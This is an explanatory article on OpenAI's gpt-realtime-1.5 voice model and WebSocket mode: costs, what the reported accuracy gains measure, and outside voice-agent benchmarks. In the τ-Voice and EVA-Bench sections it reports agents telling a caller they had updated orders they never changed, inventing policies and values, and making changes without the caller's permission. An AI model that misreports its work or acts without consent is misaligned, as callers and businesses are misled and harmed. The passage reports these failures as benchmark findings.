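# OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 voice model and the WebSocket mode of its Responses API

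## What OpenAI released in February 2026

gpt-realtime-1.5 is an artificial intelligence model that takes in speech and answers in speech. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, released it on 23 February 2026 for developers who build voice agents, such as programs that answer a company's telephone. On the same day OpenAI launched WebSocket mode, a new way for developers to connect their programs to its text models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), a dated list of changes to its developer products, has both under that date, together with gpt-audio-1.5, a sibling of the voice model for uses where nobody is waiting on the line.

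Developers use all three through an application programming interface (API). The developer's program sends text, sound or images over the internet to OpenAI's servers, which run the model and send back the output. OpenAI has several APIs. gpt-realtime-1.5 runs on the Realtime API, which is for live spoken conversation. WebSocket mode is part of the Responses API, the company's main interface for text models and agents.

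WebSocket mode is separate from the voice model, and a developer can adopt either without the other. The names are easy to confuse because a WebSocket is a general kind of internet connection, and the Realtime API had carried audio over WebSockets since its launch. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced the use of such a connection for text agents.

OpenAI promised more reliability from the voice model and more speed from WebSocket mode. The Decoder's *OpenAI ships API upgrades targeting voice reliability and agent speed for developers*, a short news report, gives OpenAI's figures for both. According to OpenAI, gpt-realtime-1.5 improves by roughly 10% in transcribing letters and digits, 5% in reasoning over audio and 7% in following instructions, while WebSocket mode speeds up agents that make many tool calls by 20 to 40%.

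### One model in place of three

Before the Realtime API, developers had to build voice assistants by chaining three models together, an arrangement called a cascade. A speech recognition model such as OpenAI's Whisper transcribed what the user said, a text model generated a reply to the transcript, and a speech synthesis model converted the reply to audio. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024), a cascade often lost emotion, emphasis and accent, and added a noticeable delay. Cues such as a sigh could be lost because the text model received only the transcribed words.

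A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly, without passing a transcript between separate models. OpenAI opened the Realtime API as a public beta on 1 October 2024 with one such model, gpt-4o-realtime-preview. The general release followed on 28 August 2025 with an improved model, gpt-realtime. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) lists the other additions, including image input and a direct connection to the telephone network. gpt-realtime-1.5 is the successor to gpt-realtime, and OpenAI has since released newer speech-to-speech models.

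Developers still use the cascade. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, recommends it to those who want to see or change the text between stages, or to replace one component without changing the others. For example, a bank might want to check a reply against its rules before the customer hears it. The cascade allows this because it produces the reply as text before turning it into speech. A speech-to-speech model gives the developer no step between the reasoning and the voice in which to make that check.

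Developers can use gpt-realtime-1.5 with or without a WebSocket on their side. OpenAI's *Realtime API with WebSocket* describes how to connect a developer's server to OpenAI's. The developer's server opens a WebSocket, sends the caller's voice in small chunks encoded as text, and receives the model's voice the same way. For browsers and mobile apps, OpenAI instead recommends WebRTC, a different technology for live audio.

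gpt-audio-1.5 needs no live connection. Developers call it through Chat Completions, an older OpenAI interface in which the program sends a message and gets an answer to it. OpenAI's *Audio and speech* suggests this route to developers who already have a text chat application and want to add sound to it. A user might record a question and get a spoken answer, and a short wait does little harm. On a telephone call the same wait would feel like a fault.

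### Text agents and their many requests

OpenAI released the Responses API on 11 March 2025. Its announcement, *New tools for building agents* (2025), described agents as systems that carry out tasks independently on a user's behalf and presented the API as the base for building them. The API came with built-in tools for searching the web, searching files and operating a computer.

A language model by itself only produces output, so it needs tools to look up a bank balance or run a program. It uses a tool by producing a tool call, a request that the developer's program run a certain function and return the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains this with a question about the weather in Paris. The developer's program sends the model the question and a description of a function called get_weather, which needs a location. The model returns a tool call naming get_weather, with "Paris" as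 the location. The program runs the function, gets 25 degrees, and sends that figure back in a second request. The model then answers that it is 25°C in Paris today.

In this exchange, the model picks the function and fills in the location. The developer's code runs the function, so the developer decides what that code may do. Voice agents work the same way. gpt-realtime-1.5 supports tool calls, which a phone agent needs to look up an order or book an appointment.

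A model can answer a question about the weather with one tool call, but harder tasks take many because the result of each call determines what to do next. In this cycle, called the agent loop, the model requests a tool call, receives the result and decides on its next step, repeating until it has what it needs for a final answer. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When asked to fix a bug, Codex searches the code for relevant files, reads them, makes edits and runs tests. Yu and Nathan, engineers at OpenAI, say that one such job takes dozens of requests to the Responses API, which together can add minutes of waiting.

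Until February 2026 those requests went over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use to fetch pages. Over HTTP, a program sends a separate request each time it needs something, and each exchange ends when the server responds. This suits an agent loop less well than it suits reading web pages, because each request in the loop differs from the previous one by little more than one tool result. According to Yu and Nathan, OpenAI's servers nevertheless treated every Codex request as independent and processed the conversation again each time.

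A WebSocket connection stays open, so either side can send a message at any time. This is useful for live speech because a caller may interrupt while the model is still talking. It also lets a program running an agent loop send a tool result over the same connection as soon as the tool finishes. InfoQ (2026) described OpenAI's change as replacing HTTP's request-and-response pattern with a persistent two-way connection.

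OpenAI's guide *WebSocket mode* recommends the feature for long jobs with many tool calls, such as those coding agents do. While the connection is open, the server keeps recent conversation state in memory, so the program needs to send only what is new. The connection doesn't carry speech, since the Responses API, as OpenAI documents it, takes text and images and returns text. A developer could put a Responses API agent in the middle of a cascade, where a faster agent loop would shorten the caller's wait, but other models would still have to convert the caller's speech to text and the agent's reply to speech.

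### What the voice model costs

OpenAI charges for gpt-realtime-1.5 by the token, the unit in which its models process text and sound. OpenAI estimates that a token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. According to its guide to Realtime costs, the user's speech comes to one token per 100 milliseconds and the model's speech to one per 50 milliseconds, so a minute of speech is 600 tokens from the user or 1,200 from the model.

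The model's specifications are in *GPT-Realtime-1.5*, its page in OpenAI's documentation. The context window is 32,000 tokens, which covers both the input and the response. A response can be at most 4,096 tokens long, which leaves about 28,000 for the instructions and the conversation so far. When a conversation outgrows this, the API drops the oldest messages by default. The model accepts text, audio and images, and produces text and audio. Its knowledge ends at 30 September 2024, so anything more recent has to come from the developer's instructions, the conversation or a tool call.

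OpenAI priced gpt-realtime-1.5 the same as gpt-realtime. Audio costs $32 per million input tokens and $64 per million output tokens, while text costs $4 and $16. Cached input, which repeats what the model processed for an earlier response, costs $0.40 per million tokens for both text and audio. Audio now costs about a third of what it did in October 2024, when the rates were $100 for input and $200 for output. Text prices have fallen less, from $5 and $20. OpenAI did not release a smaller, cheaper version of the new model that day. In *gpt-realtime-1.5 is live in Realtime API*, the launch thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complained that the full-size models were too expensive for production use.

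At these rates, a minute of the user's speech should cost about 2 cents and a minute of the model's speech just under 8. Real calls cost more. Another developer in the thread posted the usage log of a 111-second call in which the model produced 19 responses. The cost of that call at list prices is as follows.

| Tokens | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text input, new | 17,842 | $4.00 | $0.0714 |
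| Text input, cached | 89,344 | $0.40 | $0.0357 |
| Audio input, new | 2,231 | $32.00 | $0.0714 |
| Audio input, cached | 768 | $0.40 | $0.0003 |
| Text output | 554 | $16.00 | $0.0089 |
| Audio output | 1,072 | $64.00 | $0.0686 |
| Total | 111,811 | | $0.2563 |

The call cost about $0.26, or $0.14 a minute, excluding transcription. A speech-to-speech model doesn't need a transcript, but developers often want one for their records, and the Realtime API can run a separate model to transcribe what the user says. This developer used gpt-4o-transcribe, which OpenAI bills at separate rates.

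The text input count in the table is oddly high for a phone call of under two minutes. At three-quarters of a word per token, 107,186 tokens would be about 80,000 words of English. The developer asked how a session could use 111,000 tokens when the context window holds 32,000.

The context window limits each response separately, while the log adds up all 19. For every response, OpenAI's servers send the model the entire conversation so far, including the developer's instructions and tool definitions, and OpenAI counts all of it as input again. In an example from OpenAI's cost guide, a session opens with 100 text tokens of instructions and 20 audio tokens of user speech, so the input to the first response is 120 tokens. The model replies with 20 audio tokens and 10 text tokens, and the user then adds 25 tokens of speech. The input to the second response is 110 text tokens and 65 audio tokens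 (OpenAI's page prints 64), although the user has added only 25.

If a session starts with P tokens and every turn adds d more, the input over n responses totals nP + d·n(n − 1)/2. The log does not include P or d, but starting with 4,900 tokens and adding 100 per turn would produce 110,200 input tokens over 19 responses, almost exactly the 110,185 in the log. An ordinary set of instructions, counted again for each of the 19 responses, is therefore enough to explain the total.

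Some of the audio must also have been counted more than once. Even at only 50 milliseconds each, the 2,999 audio input tokens would add up to about 150 seconds of sound, which is longer than the call.

Caching keeps this affordable. In the logged call, 83% of the text input was cached, and at full input prices the same call would have cost about $0.60. The discount is not guaranteed. It applies where the start of the input matches the start of the input for an earlier response, so a developer who rewrites the instructions mid-call loses most of it for the next response. Dropping old messages from the conversation has a similar effect.

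These figures come from one call by one developer, not an average, and part of the post is inconsistent. The developer mentions a prompt of about 20,000 tokens, but the logged input averages only 5,800 tokens per response, so that prompt cannot have been part of every response in this call. If it had been, the prompt alone would have added up to 380,000 input tokens, which would cost $1.52 at the full text price, or $0.15 if every token had been cached.

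## What the reported accuracy gains measure

gpt-realtime-1.5 costs the same as gpt-realtime, so the reason to switch in February 2026 was that OpenAI said the new model was more accurate. The launch thread, *gpt-realtime-1.5 is live in Realtime API*, lists the three gains as +10.23% on alphanumeric transcription, +5% on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions, and +7% on instruction following. According to The Decoder, they come from OpenAI's internal testing.

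The thread gives the percentages without the scores behind them. It doesn't name the baseline, which is most likely gpt-realtime, and it names a test only for the reasoning figure. OpenAI's page for the model has no benchmark results.

Even the percent sign is ambiguous. If the older model got 80% of the answers right, a 10% improvement could mean that the newer one gets 90% right (ten percentage points more), 88% (a tenth more right answers) or 82% (a tenth fewer wrong answers).

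### Letters and digits

Alphanumeric transcription means writing down spoken strings such as order codes, phone numbers and the 17-character identification numbers of cars. These are harder to transcribe than ordinary sentences because the surrounding words don't help. A listener who half-hears "accident" on a call to an insurer can guess the word, but could easily mistake the code K7B for K7D, which sounds similar over the phone. A single wrong character can make a search for an order fail or return someone else's order.

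If a model's errors are independent and it gets each character right with probability p, it gets a whole code of n characters right with probability pⁿ. A small difference in accuracy per character can therefore lead to a large difference in how often the model gets the whole code right.

| Accuracy per character | Ten-character code entirely right | 17-character car number entirely right |
|---:|---:|---:|
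| 97% | 74% | 60% |
| 98% | 82% | 71% |
| 99% | 90% | 84% |

Errors tend to cluster because a burst of noise can spoil several characters at once, so somewhat more codes would be entirely correct than the table shows. The pattern still holds, and it makes OpenAI's +10.23% hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted.

If OpenAI counted whole codes, a very small improvement in per-character accuracy could explain the gain. Going from 97% to 98% per character raises the share of correct ten-character codes by 8 percentage points, or 11% in relative terms. If OpenAI counted characters, and meant percentage points or a relative gain in accuracy, the older model can't have got more than about 91% of characters right, because otherwise the new one would exceed 100%. At 91% per character, the older model would get fewer than 40% of ten-character codes right. That would be a poor record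 for a model OpenAI was already selling for customer support, so it more likely counted whole codes. The figure could also mean that the new model makes 10.23% fewer character errors, which would be a much weaker claim. Starting from 97% per character, that would raise the share of correct ten-character codes only from 74% to 76%.

The languages tested are also unknown. When OpenAI released gpt-realtime in August 2025, it said internal evaluations showed better recognition of phone numbers and car numbers in Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and French, but it published no scores. In the launch thread for gpt-realtime-1.5, OpenAI mentioned only more reliable multilingual handling.

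Developers in the thread noticed a difference. One with Dutch and Flemish customers was very happy with the new model's accuracy on codes. Another, who runs a French call centre, found it clearly better and said it took callers' corrections into account more easily. But a developer working in Japanese reported a 10% reduction in accuracy in the company's automated tests, which better instructions could probably fix. That post doesn't explain what the tests covered, so the reduction may have nothing to do with codes. The two favourable reports come from people with working products and agree with OpenAI's claim, but they are impressions, and neither gives a figure for the gain.

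### The voice model and the transcript

OpenAI announced a 10% gain in transcription for gpt-realtime-1.5. One developer in the thread couldn't see how this applied to the product, because the transcription setting in a Realtime session still named a different model, gpt-4o-transcribe.

Another developer answered that gpt-4o-transcribe only produces the optional transcript of the caller's speech, while gpt-realtime-1.5 processes the audio directly. OpenAI's Realtime API reference confirms this, describing the transcript as a guide to what the caller said that may differ from the voice model's interpretation.

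The transcript and the voice model's reply can disagree within a single turn. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), a guide for developers, gives an example in which the transcript reads "I had otoo accident" while the model replies, correctly, that the caller had an auto accident. If they disagreed about a policy number instead, nobody reading the record could tell which was right.

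Switching from gpt-realtime to gpt-realtime-1.5 doesn't change a transcript produced by gpt-4o-transcribe, so a developer whose program extracts order codes from that transcript gets no benefit. Any benefit goes to developers who have the voice model itself repeat the code to the caller or put it into a tool call.

A developer can also have the voice model write the transcript. After each turn, the program sends a second request for text only and keeps the result out of the conversation. The model can then use information from earlier in the call, such as a name the caller has already spelled, and follow detailed rules. For example, under OpenAI's sample instructions, the model should expect policy numbers in the form XXXX-XXXX but never add or remove characters to make a number fit.

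In OpenAI's examples, transcribing speech with the voice model costs three to five times as much as with the separate transcription model if the voice model processes only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it processes the whole conversation. OpenAI wrote its guide to this set-up for gpt-realtime. A developer who tried the set-up with gpt-realtime-1.5 reported in the launch thread that the model's text output was broken.

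### Big Bench Audio

Big Bench Audio is the only test OpenAI named at launch. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, made it by turning 1,000 written reasoning questions into speech with 23 synthetic voices. The company's *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) describes four kinds of question, with 250 of each. The model must work out whether an argument is logically valid, whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, how many objects of some kind are in a list, or whether a person is telling the truth, given who accuses whom of lying.

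The model answers aloud. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes the answer, and another language model compares it with the official one. Three of the four kinds of question have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed on those and got every counting question wrong would score about 37%.

The test is a poor measure of how accurately a model captures a caller's details. The grading model is told to accept misspelled names, such as Lida for Leda, but on a real call that error could mean opening the wrong account. Artificial Analysis also checked the recordings against transcripts, so the speech is clearer than a customer's would be on a bad line.

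If they are read as increases in the score, OpenAI's published gains on this test imply a result above 100%. gpt-realtime scored 82.8% in August 2025, and OpenAI reported that gpt-realtime-1.5 was 5% better. A successor, GPT-Realtime-2, followed in May 2026, and OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) put it 15.2% above gpt-realtime-1.5. If both gains are percentage points, gpt-realtime-1.5 scored 87.8% and GPT-Realtime-2 scored 103%. If both are relative, the scores are 86.9% and just over 100%. Mixing the two readings also gives a final score above 100%. The reported gains are possible only if the first one meant 5% fewer errors, which would have raised the score by less than one point.

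The absolute scores in OpenAI's May 2026 charts partly explain this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations* reports them as 81.4% for gpt-realtime-1.5 and 96.6% for GPT-Realtime-2, so the 15.2% was a difference in percentage points. But 81.4% is lower than the 82.8% OpenAI had published for gpt-realtime, the model gpt-realtime-1.5 was meant to improve on.

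Artificial Analysis found the same order when it ran the test itself. Its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed gpt-realtime at 83.3% and gpt-realtime-1.5 at 81.4% in December 2026. A two-point gap on 1,000 questions could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that the newer model reasons worse. It is stronger evidence against a five-point gain, which a test of this size should have shown.

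OpenAI may still have measured a 5% gain in February. If gpt-realtime-1.5 scored 81.4% in that comparison, gpt-realtime must have scored about 77%, well below its earlier result. If gpt-realtime scored 82.8% again, the new model must have reached about 87%. Either way, something in the test setup differed from the published tests, perhaps the instructions to the model or the way OpenAI graded the answers. Nobody outside OpenAI can check which, and the +5% is not a good reason for a developer to expect better reasoning from gpt-realtime-1.5.

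The later gain is much better supported, but it depends on how much the model reasons before answering, which developers can set in GPT-Realtime-2. OpenAI's 96.6% is for the "high" level. Artificial Analysis measured 93.3% at "medium" and only 71.8% at "minimal", almost ten points below gpt-realtime-1.5. Neither company's figures include a score for "low", the default. By December 2026 several models scored above 98%, with the best at 99.8%, so the test is no longer useful for comparing the leading models.

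### Instruction following

OpenAI didn't name the test behind the +7% in the launch thread. It was probably "MultiChallenge audio", which OpenAI had used six months earlier. In August 2025 it reported that gpt-realtime scored 30.5% on that test, up from 20.6% for its December 2024 model. MultiChallenge is a written test of whether a model follows instructions and remembers details over several turns of conversation. OpenAI selected the questions that would work as speech and converted them to audio with a synthetic voice.

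Others made their own spoken versions of MultiChallenge. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), which presents a family of speech models, describes removing questions full of tables, web addresses and mathematical symbols, and producing one version with the conversation history in text and another with it in speech. "MultiChallenge audio" scores from different companies are therefore not comparable.

In May 2026 OpenAI switched to a test with almost the same name, Audio MultiChallenge, from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) contains 452 English conversations recorded with 47 people speaking in their own words. The recordings include hesitations and background noise. The model may have to remember a user's nut allergy when later asked for a dessert recipe, or notice the sound of rain before recommending an outfit.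 A category called voice editing covers people who change their minds mid-sentence, as in "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six."

Every model receives the same conversation up to the last turn and answers only that turn. Each conversation has about four criteria, and a model passes only if its answer meets all of them. As with codes, the result depends heavily on the unit, here criteria or whole conversations. When gpt-realtime answered in speech, it met 63% of the criteria on average but passed only 20% of the conversations, and 17% of those on voice editing.

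The test contains only conversations hard enough to make one of two older models fail. The people recording them kept going until either GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro did. These pass rates therefore don't mean that gpt-realtime fails four calls out of five.

In Scale AI's public *AudioMultiChallenge* ranking, gpt-realtime scored 20.35% with spoken answers and gpt-realtime-1.5 scored 34.73%. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 14-point gap. With written answers, the scores were 23.45% and 29.87%, a gap of about six points, and the margins overlap.

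| Test | gpt-realtime | gpt-realtime-1.5 | GPT-Realtime-2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Big Bench Audio, figures from OpenAI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 96.6% (high) |
| Big Bench Audio, figures from Artificial Analysis | 83.3% | 81.4% | 96.6% (high) |
| MultiChallenge audio, figure from OpenAI | 30.5% | – | – |
| Audio MultiChallenge, spoken answers | 20.35% | 34.73% | 48.5% (xhigh) |
| Audio MultiChallenge, written answers | 23.45% | 29.87% | – |

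On the same test, with spoken answers, gpt-realtime-1.5 improved by 14 percentage points. The 30.5% from August 2025 and the 34.7% in OpenAI's May 2026 charts are only about four points apart, but they come from different tests with similar names, so the gap between them doesn't measure the model's improvement.

Scale AI's results are the best evidence for any of OpenAI's three claims, and they suggest that +7% understates the gain for spoken answers. The gain for written answers is close to 7 points, but nothing connects OpenAI's figure to this test. The model that grades the spoken answers reads the text that accompanies the audio, so the scores don't measure how the voice sounds.

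OpenAI reported a further gain of 13.8% for GPT-Realtime-2, which is again a difference in percentage points, from 34.7% to 48.5%. OpenAI measured it with reasoning set to "xhigh", the model's highest level, so developers who leave the setting at "low" may not see the same gain.

### What early customers reported

OpenAI's launch also included feedback from two customers. Genspark, which makes AI agents that can place phone calls for users, reported that its connection rate had nearly doubled, to 66%, and that errors on calls had halved. Sendbird, which sells customer-service software, praised how the model handled interruptions.

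The earlier figure, 43.7%, appears in a post on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products. The post, by Rohan Chaubey and dated 26 February 2026 according to hunted.space's *gpt-realtime-1.5 by OpenAI* (2026), reports that the "human connection rate" rose from that figure to 66%, an increase of about half and short of doubling. Product Hunt's *gpt-realtime-1.5 by OpenAI* also reports a "perfect score" in 97.9% of scored conversations, but doesn't explain who scored them or what counted as perfect.

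Neither post defines "connection rate." If it means the share of calls that reached a person, it depends on whom Genspark's agents called and at what time of day, as well as on the model. Neither post reports how many calls Genspark compared or whether it changed anything else when it switched models. Halving the number of errors would matter a great deal to a company that makes phone calls, but without an error count, these remain statements by customers OpenAI chose to feature.

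### Collecting names and codes over several turns

A person taking down a code over the phone can ask the caller to spell it, then read it back and correct any mistakes, so they don't have to catch it the first time. *Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, September 2026) introduces τ-Elicitation, a test of whether voice agents do this well. Ray works at Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, and Barres at Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies. The test covers GPT-Realtime-2 and two rivals from Google and xAI. It addresses the task that the +10.23% figure was supposed to be about, but it doesn't include gpt-realtime-1.5, so it can't confirm or refute that figure.

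In each of 200 tasks, the agent calls a customer about a record with a missing value, asks for the value and submits it once. The values are of ten kinds, including names, codes, dates, email addresses and medications. Half the values are easy and half are hard. A hard code, for example, is longer or has characters that are easy to confuse. A language model with a synthetic voice plays the customer. It spells accurately when asked and corrects mistakes when the agent reads them back, which makes it more patient than many real customers. A program then checks whether the submitted value exactly matches the correct one.

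Each task runs under three conditions: an ordinary call, a noisy line, and a call in which the customer interrupts and restarts sentences. Ray and Barres's main measure counts a task as a success only if the agent gets the value right in all three. By that measure, GPT-Realtime-2 succeeded on 20% of tasks at its highest reasoning level and 15% at its lowest. The best system, xAI's Grok Voice, scored 41%. On ordinary calls alone, GPT-Realtime-2 got 44.5% right at its highest level. An agent that exchanged text with the customer got all 200 tasks right, so the tasks were not too difficult in themselves.

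Accuracy varied greatly with the kind of value. Across all the systems, agents got 60% of dates and 47% of phone numbers right under all three conditions, but only 25% of codes, 8% of email addresses and under 2% of medications. Dates and phone numbers have a fixed format that rules out many mistakes, while an unfamiliar drug name has far fewer constraints.

Ray and Barres also recorded what happened between the first hearing and the final answer. GPT-Realtime-2, at its highest reasoning level, got 69% of values wrong at first. It checked 66% of the wrong values, by reading them back or asking for a spelling, but also half of the right ones. Only 27% of the errors it checked ended up correct. Agents often repeated the same mistake or made up a new value, even though the customer was there to correct them.

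The agents did considerably better in a second round of calls, when their instructions required them to ask for a spelling or read the value back, correct any mistake, and get the customer's confirmation before submitting. GPT-Realtime-2's success under all three conditions rose from 20% to 38.5% at the highest reasoning level, and from 15% to 45.5% at the lowest. The instructions made far more difference than the extra reasoning. Calls took 21 to 28 seconds longer across the systems. A developer can give gpt-realtime-1.5 the same instructions, though how well it would follow them is untested.

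A single run overstates a model's reliability even when conditions stay the same. With the stricter instructions, GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest level scored 74.5%, 75.5% and 77% in three rounds of ordinary calls. But it got only 103 of the 200 tasks (51.5%) right in every round, because it failed different tasks each time.

Most business calls also need more than one detail. In calls with three missing values, agents got 75% of the individual values right but all three right in only 53% of calls. When the system checked each value as it came in and let the agent try again, success on calls with several values rose from 64% to 82%. The business needs existing records for this check, such as a list of order numbers, and it has none for a new customer's email address.

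## How often the model completes a spoken task

To change a caller's order, a voice agent has to take down the order number correctly, confirm who is calling, find the order, follow the company's rules and make the right change in its records. OpenAI presented gpt-realtime-1.5 as more reliable, but none of the three percentages it gave measures how often the model finishes a caller's task correctly. Three outside groups measured this in 2026.

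All three report pass@1, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly at the first attempt. An agent gets no credit for a half-finished task. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and correct her address. The agent has to make four changes in the shop's database: exchange the puzzle, and correct the address on two orders and on her profile. A Google model corrected the profile, told her it had also updated the orders, and never exchanged the puzzle, so it scored zero.

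The three groups set up their tests differently:

- τ-Voice, from the customer-service company Sierra, has 278 tasks, of which 114 are in retail, 50 in airlines and 114 in telecoms. A language model with a synthetic voice plays the caller. After the call, the test compares the company's database with the correct version and checks that the agent told the caller what it should have.
- EVA-Bench, from the business software company ServiceNow, also uses a simulated caller. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, ran 213 scenarios five times each on 12 systems. The scenarios cover airline customer service, human resources in healthcare, and IT support.
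- Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 uses real speech but no conversation. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, had 12 people record 100 spoken requests. An agent passes if it makes exactly the right tool calls with the right details. Lin and colleagues call OpenAI's model "GPT-Realtime", but their footnote leads to the page for gpt-realtime-1.5.

### Clean calls and difficult calls

Ray and colleagues ran every τ-Voice task under two conditions, both with telephone-quality sound. In the clean condition, callers have American accents, there is no background noise, and nobody interrupts. In the realistic condition, callers have a range of accents, there is traffic or a television in the background, and parts of the sound drop out. Callers also cough, interrupt, murmur "mm-hmm" and speak to other people in the room.

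The three voice models, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, completed 31 to 51% of tasks on clean calls and 26 to 38% on realistic ones. GPT-5, an OpenAI text model that reasons before it answers, completed 85% of tasks in writing. The results for gpt-realtime-1.5 are below, next to those for GPT-5 and for GPT-4.1, an older text model that doesn't reason first.

| Tasks | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | gpt-realtime-1.5, clean | gpt-realtime-1.5, realistic |
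|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retail | 81% | 76% | 71% | 45% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 48% | 40% |
| Telecom | 90% | 34% | 28% | 21% |
| All | 85% | 54% | 49% | 35% |

On realistic calls, gpt-realtime-1.5 is about 50 points behind GPT-5, but speech accounts for less than half of that gap. GPT-4.1 is 31 points behind GPT-5 with no speech involved. On clean calls, gpt-realtime-1.5 comes within five or six points of GPT-4.1 in every domain, and difficult conditions lower its score by another 14. This breakdown is rough because GPT-4.1 and gpt-realtime-1.5 are different models, but it suggests that better handling of speech alone would not bring the voice model close to GPT-5.

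The overall average of 49% also obscures large differences between kinds of work. On clean calls, the model completed 71% of retail tasks, the highest rate of any voice model in any domain, but only 28% of telecom tasks, where xAI's model completed 58%.

Ray and colleagues ran the retail tasks twice. The two clean runs averaged 67.5%, so if the first run scored 71%, the second must have scored about 64%. A seven-point difference between identical runs is a reason to distrust small gaps between models. The drop from clean to realistic calls was nearly 25 points across both runs, which is much too large to be chance.

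Ray and colleagues added each difficulty separately to the clean retail calls to see which lowered the success rate most. The rate for gpt-realtime-1.5 fell from 71% to 67% with noise and poor sound, to 60% with accents, and to 57% with interruptions and irrelevant sounds. With all of them combined, it fell to 45%.

The evidence on accents is mixed. Bogavelli and colleagues found no significant effect on gpt-realtime-1.5 when their simulated caller used a single French-accented voice. The callers in τ-Voice had several accents and also differed in how fast and how clearly they spoke, so some of the 11 points that τ-Voice attributes to accents may come from differences in speed and clarity. Both tests used synthetic accents, so neither establishes how the model copes with real callers.

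In EVA-Bench, coffee-shop noise lowered the model's accuracy score by 8 points and its score for the caller's experience by 23. The noise mainly affected the timing of its replies and how efficiently it moved the conversation along.

### Why calls fail

Two people examined 91 failed τ-Voice calls and identified the first serious mistake in each. Ray and colleagues chose tasks that text models could do but most voice agents could not, and tasks that most voice agents could do only on clean calls. The calls involve all three companies' models, with no separate count for gpt-realtime-1.5.

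The agent made the first serious mistake in 77 of the 91 calls. In 29 of those 77, it made an error of reasoning or procedure, such as changing the wrong item. In 26, about a third, it misheard the caller. In 12 it made something up, and in the other ten it stopped responding or ran out of time.

Mishearing did the most harm at the start of a call, when the agent had to confirm the caller's identity. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and so could not continue. Ray and Barres found the same weakness in GPT-Realtime-2 when they tested separately how well it collected names and codes.

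The simulated caller made the first serious mistake in the remaining 14 calls, so τ-Voice probably understates the agents' abilities slightly. EVA-Bench reduces this problem by using software to check whether the simulated caller followed its instructions and to rerun the call if it didn't. In a check of four systems, 12% of calls needed a rerun.

On EVA-Bench, gpt-realtime-1.5 confirmed the caller's identity in 93% of calls and made exactly the right database changes in 73.9%. Its accuracy score was lower, at 46.7%, because that score also requires the agent to keep to the company's policies and the facts it has, and to say codes, dates and amounts correctly.

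A language model judged the conversations and flagged at least one policy violation in 69% of the calls that gpt-realtime-1.5 handled. Across all the systems, common violations were making a change without the caller's explicit permission and inventing a policy. Either might matter to a business even when the database ends up correct.

gpt-realtime-1.5 rarely misspoke, but when it did, the errors were of a kind callers can't easily notice. It read out a ten-digit medical identification number with only nine digits, and gave the facility code IXC as IXP. A caller who writes down the wrong code has no way of knowing until it fails.

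The most accurate system in EVA-Bench was a cascade built around GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI text model. It scored 50.4% on accuracy, not clearly better than gpt-realtime-1.5's 46.7%. EVA-Bench also has a standard for the caller's experience, which covers the timing and length of replies and whether the conversation keeps moving forward. The cascade replied so slowly that it met this standard in fewer than 1% of calls, compared with 56.6% for gpt-realtime-1.5. Of the 12 systems, only gpt-realtime-1.5 scored above 40% on both accuracy and experience.

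This comparison is somewhat unfair to cascades. Bogavelli and colleagues used default settings throughout and left out techniques that companies use to make cascades faster, such as starting to prepare a reply before the caller finishes speaking.

### Speakers who hesitate or change their minds

Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 tests voice systems on 100 recordings of human speech, in which many speakers pause, say "um", abandon a sentence or correct themselves. gpt-realtime-1.5 handled 60 of the recordings correctly, more than any of the other five systems. Google's Gemini Live 3.1 came second with 54, and a cascade of Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech synthesiser got 45 right.

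A lead of six recordings out of 100 is not enough to show that OpenAI's model is better than Google's, because each score has a margin of error of nearly ten points. Every system received the same recordings, so comparing the results recording by recording would be more precise, but Lin and colleagues report only totals. Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply to 22 recordings, although it made exactly the right tool calls in three of them. Counting those three as successes would halve OpenAI's lead.

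The kind of request mattered much more than which of the two models handled it. gpt-realtime-1.5 completed 96% of the finance requests but only 31% of the housing ones, which include searching for flats within a budget and changing search filters. It completed 75% of the easy requests, which need one tool call, and 43% of the hard ones, which need several and may contain conflicting conditions. It scored 0.876 for choosing tools and 0.680 for filling in their details.

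Self-corrections are a good test of whether an agent acts too soon. In one recording, the speaker asks for flights to Rome on 1 June, then changes the destination to Milan and the date to 3 June. Only gpt-realtime-1.5 got everything right. Gemini Live 3.1 started searching for flights to Rome more than two seconds before the speaker had finished.

On recordings with self-corrections, gpt-realtime-1.5 scored 0.588, close to its overall score of 0.600. Lin and colleagues describe these recordings as the hardest challenge and point out that even the best system failed on more than 40% of them, but gpt-realtime-1.5 did slightly worse on recordings with pauses, at 0.556. The other systems had more trouble with corrections. The cascade fell from 0.450 overall to 0.176, which Lin and colleagues attribute to Whisper finalising its transcript before the correction arrived.

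All of these results depend on very few recordings. The score of 0.588 equals 10 out of 17, and the other systems' scores also fit fractions of 17, but Lin and colleagues mention 21 scenarios with self-corrections and don't explain the difference. If there were 17 recordings, each one changes a score by about six percentage points, and OpenAI's model beat Gemini Live 2.5, the next best system on corrections, by two recordings.

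### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

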